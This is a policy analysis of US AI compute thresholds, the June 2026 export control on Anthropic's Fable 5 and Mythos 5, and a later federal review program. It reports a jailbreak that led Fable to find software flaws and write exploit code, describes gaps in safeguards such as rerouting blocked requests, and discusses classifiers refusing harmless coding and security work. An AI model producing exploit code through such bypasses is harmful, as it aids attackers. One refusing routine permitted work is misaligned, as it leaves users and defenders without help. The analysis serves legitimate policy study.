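Governments have also tried to identify powerful AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The active parameters are the weights that the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, while training it on 42 trillion would take just over 10²⁶. A developer who knows the limit can therefore plan a training run to finish below it.

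President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, their security for the weights and the results of their safety tests. It did not require a licence. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

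A week before that, the outgoing administration had made the same number the threshold for a licence requirement. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Developers could still sell access to a model over the internet. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, shows that the conditions for approved data centres expressly did not restrict such access.

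No developer ever had to comply with the rule. The GAO, Congress's audit office, gives its main compliance date as 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced plans to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS deleted it in the November 2026 rule, but BIS had told its officials not to enforce it.

Like the EAR's controls on most other software, the control on model weights did not apply to anything the owner had published. The conditions for data centres also stated that nothing in them would "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". This gave developers an incentive to publish, because a developer whose model had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations might have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them for everyone, including users in China.

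Second, a developer that published a very strong model could also have freed its competitors' closed models from control, because BIS did not intend to control closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight one. The exemption makes sense, since requiring a licence for one copy achieves little if anyone can download another. But publication is hard to undo. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they have published them.

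The exemption for published models was probably too weak an incentive to make a leading American developer give its model away. Companies that earn their money by selling access would lose far more by publishing a model than by applying for a licence, and the rule had exceptions for many transfers to allied countries. The exemption might have mattered more to a company that was undecided about publishing.

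### Did developers stop just below the line?

If developers had deliberately stayed below Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, many models should have finished just below it and few just above, a pattern economists call "bunching". There is little sign of this in the public record while the order was in force. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. That is 38 percent of the threshold, so Meta could have more than doubled the training without having to report it under the order.

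xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went well past the line. The research group Epoch AI estimated that its Grok 3 model took several times 10²⁶ operations. Musk announced in early January 2025 that the main stage of training was complete, more than two weeks before Trump revoked the order. By then xAI could expect the revocation, so this is not a perfect test of whether the order deterred anyone. It does show that the prospect of having to report did not stop one developer from training a much larger model.

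In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov noted there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

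In 2026, staying below 10²⁶ gained a developer almost nothing under federal export law, because BIS had stopped enforcing 4E091 the previous year. It resembles avoidance at first sight because 10²⁶ was still a legal threshold in California. SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect that January, uses it to define the models subject to its disclosure duties, so staying below could spare a developer some of the reports required for a new model.

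Greater efficiency is a simpler explanation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If the training runs of 40 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, half would be below the threshold. If better methods then let every developer get the same results with a third of the computing, 39 of the 40 would be below it, even if no developer were trying to avoid it. A threefold gain is plausible, as Nesov guessed at about that much from new training methods in 2026.

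This explanation is incomplete, because developers could have spent the savings on a larger model. But a larger model costs more every time a customer uses it, and computing not used for a final training run can be used for research or serving customers. A company might well prefer several efficient models to one very large one. Anthropic's own account of its motives is not conclusive, but Kaplan also reports that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations. A developer trying to get the most out of an unregulated model would go close to the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

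Testing whether companies design models to stay below the threshold would require the exact number of operations for each model, counted in the same way. Public estimates are too rough. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. An error that large could move a model from one side of the threshold to the other. The statement that most models fell below the threshold is not enough either, because it does not show whether a run used 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations or 2 × 10²⁵.

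With exact figures, investigators could divide the 40 imaginary models into ten equal bands on the logarithmic scale, each holding four. Two of the bands meet at the line:

| Operations | No avoidance | Every model 21 percent cheaper to train | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 10²⁶ to 1.26 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If companies design models to avoid a threshold, there should be a surplus of models just below it and a shortage just above. A general gain in efficiency wouldn't leave that shortage, because it moves models into both ranges as well as out of them. The pattern would be more convincing evidence of avoidance if it appeared only after a government announced the threshold, disappeared when the threshold was removed, and was stronger among developers the law covers. Training plans would also help, especially any that showed a company cutting a run short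 as it approached 10²⁶ operations while the model was still improving at a reasonable cost.

Investigators would have to check what a developer had left out of its count of training operations. A company might train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to teach a smaller one whose own training stays below the limit. Whether the larger model's operations count depends on how the rule is written. Kaplan raises a related problem with a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. That measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

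A chip that scores lower on the controlled measure is usually weaker for at least some purposes. The number of operations used to train an AI model is a much less reliable guide to what the model can do, and as training methods improve, the same number of operations can produce a more dangerous model. A developer could truthfully report fewer than 10²⁶ operations for a model that writes better cyberattacks than an older model trained with more. The US government's newer threshold for covered frontier models is based directly on cyber abilities, but it is secret, so outsiders could not check whether models cluster just below it.

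## What happened when an AI model was put under export control?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export control by private letter, three days after their release. Anthropic had no published limit to stay below. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic described its safeguards during and after the episode, so readers can separate much of what it changed under pressure from what it had already decided to do.

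### Earlier trouble over Mythos

Since April, Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview only with selected defenders, through a program named Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic started with 12 American technology and financial companies, then added about 40 software companies after consulting US security agencies. It gave officials a list of 111 more organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

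According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign company's access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked the access without being threatened. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

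On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was released to everyone, although Anthropic had at first considered a Mythos model too dangerous for the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). CEPA, a foreign-policy research institute, reports that the US and British governments both reviewed Fable before the release, and Anthropic says it had explicit US approval.

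### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak. Its researchers got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

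Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and it warned of civil and criminal penalties.

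The order applied to foreigners, so an American in Texas could lawfully have continued to use Fable. So could a permanent resident, because the EAR treat permanent residents like citizens. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not, even as an employee of Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including its American customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

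Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable remained under export control. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

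Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The model with weaker safeguards had come back first because Anthropic could name the organizations that would use it, which was not possible for a product open to the public.

### Two legal grounds

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows Commerce to send "is-informed" letters about military-intelligence users.

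Lawyers disputed whether either power covered what Commerce had done. Mayer Brown pointed out that the Act's definition of technology requires an item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary, and that Commerce had not identified one. Commerce had named only the two models themselves as the things under control.

A larger difficulty was whether a customer who sends Fable a question and reads the answer has received an export. BIS had concluded in its three opinions on cloud computing that using a program on someone else's server was generally not an export of the program. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to a technology does not by itself count as its "release". A Fable user never sees the model weights or the source code. The essay considers Commerce's possible reply that access might eventually give away the technology,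 because a foreign company could send Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). But people can also work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, and the EAR still do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested another argument Commerce could make. Some of Fable's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controlling those answers, but not stopping a Canadian from asking Fable to summarize a contract, unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's safeguards failed to separate the two kinds of request. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill meant to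 cover remote use, but it was not yet law.

The military-intelligence rule was an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it concerns users linked to China, Russia and a few other countries. Mayer Brown accepted that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described an expansion of controls from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model.

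Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework "plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan afterwards that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Commerce's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers abroad. The weakness over customers is a problem for the government because its stated worry was what users might do with a jailbreak.

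### No interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

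Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick in June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's response answers only part of that question. It fits the power to send letters, but it does not explain how Commerce could use the separate power over emerging technologies without that process.

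Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. No published assessment from before 12 June shows what CAISI had concluded. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to attribute the emergency to weak safeguards alone, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter went out.

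MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step toward industry standards. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up that voluntary system and disclaimed any licensing requirement, ten days before the letter.

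### A customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, had been building Fable into its product and employed developers in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

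The company argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which another law protects from certain economic sanctions.

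Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted and gave the government grounds to ask for dismissal. Legion could reply that Commerce has kept the option of reimposing them. There is no public report of a ruling, so the legal questions appear to remain open, and another developer that receives such a letter has no court decision to rely on.

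A developer in Anthropic's position also has a practical reason to negotiate, since it may be faster than going to court. Anthropic recovered Fable in 18 days. In a separate case that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon in March, a judge did not rule in its favour until late August.

### What the bypass was worth to an attacker

The administration argued that Anthropic had learned of a serious risk and declined to deal with it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) quotes Sacks as writing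 that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Officials treated Fable differently from its competitors because of the capabilities behind its safeguards. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. According to Albergotti's source, the controls also arose partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

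Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and denied, through a source, that it had refused to resolve the issue. In its June 12 statement, it described a small number of minor, known flaws and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Government testers, outside organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

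Anthropic published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could also produce the same attack demonstration. The June 12 statement had not mentioned that demonstration, so customers who read only that statement would have thought the finding slightly less serious than it was.

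Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic about the bypass. On 14 June a group of them published an open letter asking the government to reconsider, and by 23 June more than 100 people had signed it, including some from Adobe and Nvidia. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that determined attackers can get past safeguards, but pointed out that this is true of all such models. Defenders also routinely inspect code for flaws. AI Village argued that independent programmers, many of them outside the United States, need AI to repair flaws before attackers use them, and that the order had taken away two of the best models for this. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its contents.

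The signatories defended Anthropic but rated its Mythos models lower than the company did. They wrote that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", while Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 could do this more effectively than any other model. The administration had accepted the company's estimate and acted on it. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos gave officials a reason to take Fable off the market, whereas Apple lost little by advertising the G4 as a weapon.

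Anthropic has the better evidence about the bypass itself. It named the models it compared, and nobody has published a contrary test, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials may have worried more about the next jailbreak than this one, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow. A narrow bypass is only weak evidence that a broad one exists, and a ban on all foreign users was a severe response. The ban would have been easier to defend if the underlying model was as dangerous as some officials believed.

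On 11 June, the day Jassy called Bessent, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source. A US official later gave a narrower account in AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Other defences may still stop an attacker who has found a vulnerability, and the official's account does not support "almost all". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP. The finding came from testing on which Anthropic and US agencies cooperated, and neither account shows that a member of the public could have done the same with Fable.

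### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people suspected another motive, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over a contract earlier in the year. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and made the designation on 3 March, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. The designation, which no American company had received before, barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

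Anthropic sued over the supply chain risk designation, calling it retaliation for the company's views on AI safety (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California agreed. She concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026) and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But on 25 September, in a separate, narrower case, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies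 Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

Sacks wrote that people who connected the export controls to the earlier Pentagon dispute were "wrong", and a White House official told Axios that the two were "completely unrelated". Hegseth made these denials less convincing by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. CEPA saw a pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time the company refused a request. Just Security noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, and could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons.

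Some facts favour the officials. Relations had improved since April, and the administration had approved most of the expansion of Glasswing. The alarm came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to harm it. Commerce also restored the models within three weeks, which would be unlikely if it were pursuing a vendetta. Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's conduct in the spring is not evidence of what Lutnick intended in June.

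The quarrel could have influenced how officials treated Anthropic without being the reason for the controls. Officials complained to Axios about Anthropic's attitude as much as its technology, and one source said the company might only need to leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Because officials already distrusted Anthropic, they probably gave it less time to explain a test result than they would have given another developer. If so, developers may learn that good relations with the administration protect them at least as well as strong safeguards.

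### What Anthropic changed

The clearest change was Fable's new safety classifier, which Anthropic worked with the government to train. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic said it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how large the increase would be, but even a small one would affect many people. If users sent a million harmless coding requests a day and the share wrongly blocked rose from 1 percent to 2 percent, another 10,000 requests would fail every day.

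Before the order, Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being dangerous. This "safety margin" was larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and many users had complained about the refusals. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests within the margin, not the dangerous abilities it was meant to protect, so the new classifier tightened restrictions on work that Anthropic itself considered routine.

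The change probably improved security only slightly, and it seems to have done more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers. When Fable blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may still get much the same help.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier and broader access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It offered staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic set up a program for outside researchers to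 report jailbreaks of Fable, announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and began work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic wrote that its promises combined existing work with new proposals. It had already been cooperating with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The table separates what was in place when Fable launched from what came after the order.

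| Practice | At launch on 9 June | After the order | Role of the export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | Fable for the public, Mythos for trusted partners | Same arrangement | None |
| Keeping customers' data for 30 days | Required for Fable | No change announced | None |
| Safety classifiers | Widest safety margin Anthropic had used | New classifier for the reported technique | Main cause |
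| Refusals of harmless requests | Already common | More frequent | Main cause |
| Government testing before release | Nearly two years of cooperation | Promise of earlier and broader access | Partial cause |
| Telling officials about jailbreaks | Some cooperation, extent unclear | Promise to notify them quickly | Probably a partial cause |

The 30-day rule lets Anthropic search past conversations for successful jailbreaks. Some customers do not want a supplier to keep their data, but Anthropic accepted that drawback before Commerce sent its letter. In the month before the launch, the company had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, so neither measure should be credited to the order.

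Officials say they made the earlier threat of controls around the beginning of June, so it could have influenced some final decisions about the launch, but it cannot explain why Anthropic held back Mythos in April. The June executive order may also have contributed to earlier government access, since it already asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The export control probably made Anthropic promise more, and sooner, than it would have under a purely voluntary system.

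None of these changes made Anthropic less open with the government. It had just lost its best product for 18 days, so it had good reason to cooperate, and hiding the bypass would not have helped because Amazon had found it. Other developers could react differently. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in June that the order might discourage laboratories from being transparent with officials. The official who told Axios that models at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration had also given competitors a reason to argue that their own models were weaker.

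Five senators worried about how the government had obtained the changes. In August they asked what legal authority officials had to require changes to a model, formally or informally, when the alternative was an export control. Their letter also warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American developers overcorrected and their products came to seem unreliable (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, found it strange that the bureau that had stopped Fable was allowing advanced AI chip exports to China in return for a share of the revenue.

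Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's June 30 letter: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter contains no criteria for that decision and no right to a hearing or an appeal. If Anthropic promptly reported a serious new jailbreak, as it committed to do, the report might give Commerce a reason to restore the controls.

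## How have AI developers changed their releases since?

Leading AI developers other than Anthropic have changed their releases under a program that President Trump created in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The program carries no criminal penalties, unlike the order under which Anthropic dealt with Commerce. The executive order calls the program voluntary, but developers have had to judge for themselves how optional it is.

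### What the order asks for

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a secret benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that protects civilian networks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian one such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

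Under the voluntary part of the program, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to use the model early.

Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which itself comes before the public launch. A developer that wanted banks and hospitals to have its model on 1 October would give it to officials at the start of September. The order sets no length for the partner-only stage that follows, so a full review could delay a public launch by well over a month, unless the developer used the time for testing it would have done anyway.

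Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for developers to build models that fall just below it, but they can learn roughly where it is if they have the right to ask whether a model is covered. For example, if a developer asks about three versions of a model that score 60, 70 and 80 on its own hacking test, and officials say that only the last is covered, the threshold probably lies between 70 and 80. The developer could then train the final version to score 70. No developer is known to have done this, and officials could refuse to answer repeated questions about similar models.

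The White House completed the framework in early August without publishing it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

### Voluntary or licensed?

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes the program as short of formal licensing, and warns that it may miss dangerous models if major developers opt out. An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly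 block any attempt.

Critics consider the disclaimer irrelevant to how the program works. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does. Conner sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and argues that a program is not really voluntary when the government punishes companies for refusing its requests. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also calls the result a de facto, involuntary preapproval system.

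The order's wording supports the critics more than the disclaimer suggests. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, while section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore send its letter to Anthropic without breaching the order. Section 5 also creates no right to enforce the order in court. Just Security's point about judges applies best to a permit scheme the government openly imposes. When a company agrees to an informal request, there may be no government decision to challenge.

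Companies also cannot choose whether the NSA designates their models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the agency can do so through a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as accepting that the next step, handing over access, is optional. But a company that declines would have a model that the NSA considers dangerous and no official has reviewed, which is an uncomfortable position after what happened to Fable.

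Industry executives also told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns after the launch (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). People familiar with the framework expected it to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description for those three companies, whose models are strong enough to attract a letter from Commerce, but not for developers of clearly weaker models, which officials have little reason to stop.

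The program could become compulsory later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order rules out licensing but creates the benchmark a licensing system would need.

### OpenAI's thirteen-day delay

OpenAI was the first company to go through the new process. It had planned to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to everyone on 26 June, but shortly before then two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and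 approved it.

About 20 companies got access on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three models, OpenAI wrote that it was restricting access at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Altman had described a more active role for the government in a memo to staff, writing that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

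OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits in the short term because it considered them the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. By then OpenAI was already expanding the preview to other countries, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after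 the preview began.

OpenAI attributed the delay to the government's request and did not mention export control. Conner inferred that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. Axios' source said instead that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the letter to Anthropic, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's decision to give up a public launch that it was still planning and plainly preferred is not explained by those earlier talks, which show only how officials knew about the model. Commerce had forced a competitor's best model off the market two weeks before, and the possibility of a similar letter must have made the request harder to refuse. Conner's inference is sound, although no OpenAI executive has confirmed it.

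It is less clear whether the talks changed the model itself. Altman said on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026). They could have been new limits on hacking or minor adjustments to the launch plan.

OpenAI did describe the safeguards in place when the preview began. It trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Safety classifiers also check answers on hacking and biology as the model writes them. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model checks the whole conversation. The system withholds the answer if the larger model classifies it as disallowed. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes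 delay or block legitimate security work.

OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It attributed the stronger safeguards to the model's greater abilities, which fits the timing better than export control does. OpenAI had spent several weeks before 26 June attacking and repairing its system, so some of the work probably began before Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

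### A strong model and a stricter twin

Leading developers now commonly offer a general model with strong safeguards and a less restricted version for users they have vetted. Attackers and defenders ask a model for many of the same things, so a classifier that stops one group also obstructs the other. For example, when Google tested models on finding flaws in new code for its Chrome browser, it left out competitors' models more recent than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because their safeguards made them refuse the task, according to *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026). A developer that can identify defenders can sell them a version that does not refuse such tasks.

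The table shows when three developers introduced restricted models or versions.

| Date in 2026 | Restricted model or version | Who could use it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | Danger of its hacking abilities |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Security work that normal safeguards block |
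| 9 June | Anthropic's Mythos 5, beside Fable 5 | A few Glasswing partners | Danger of its hacking abilities |
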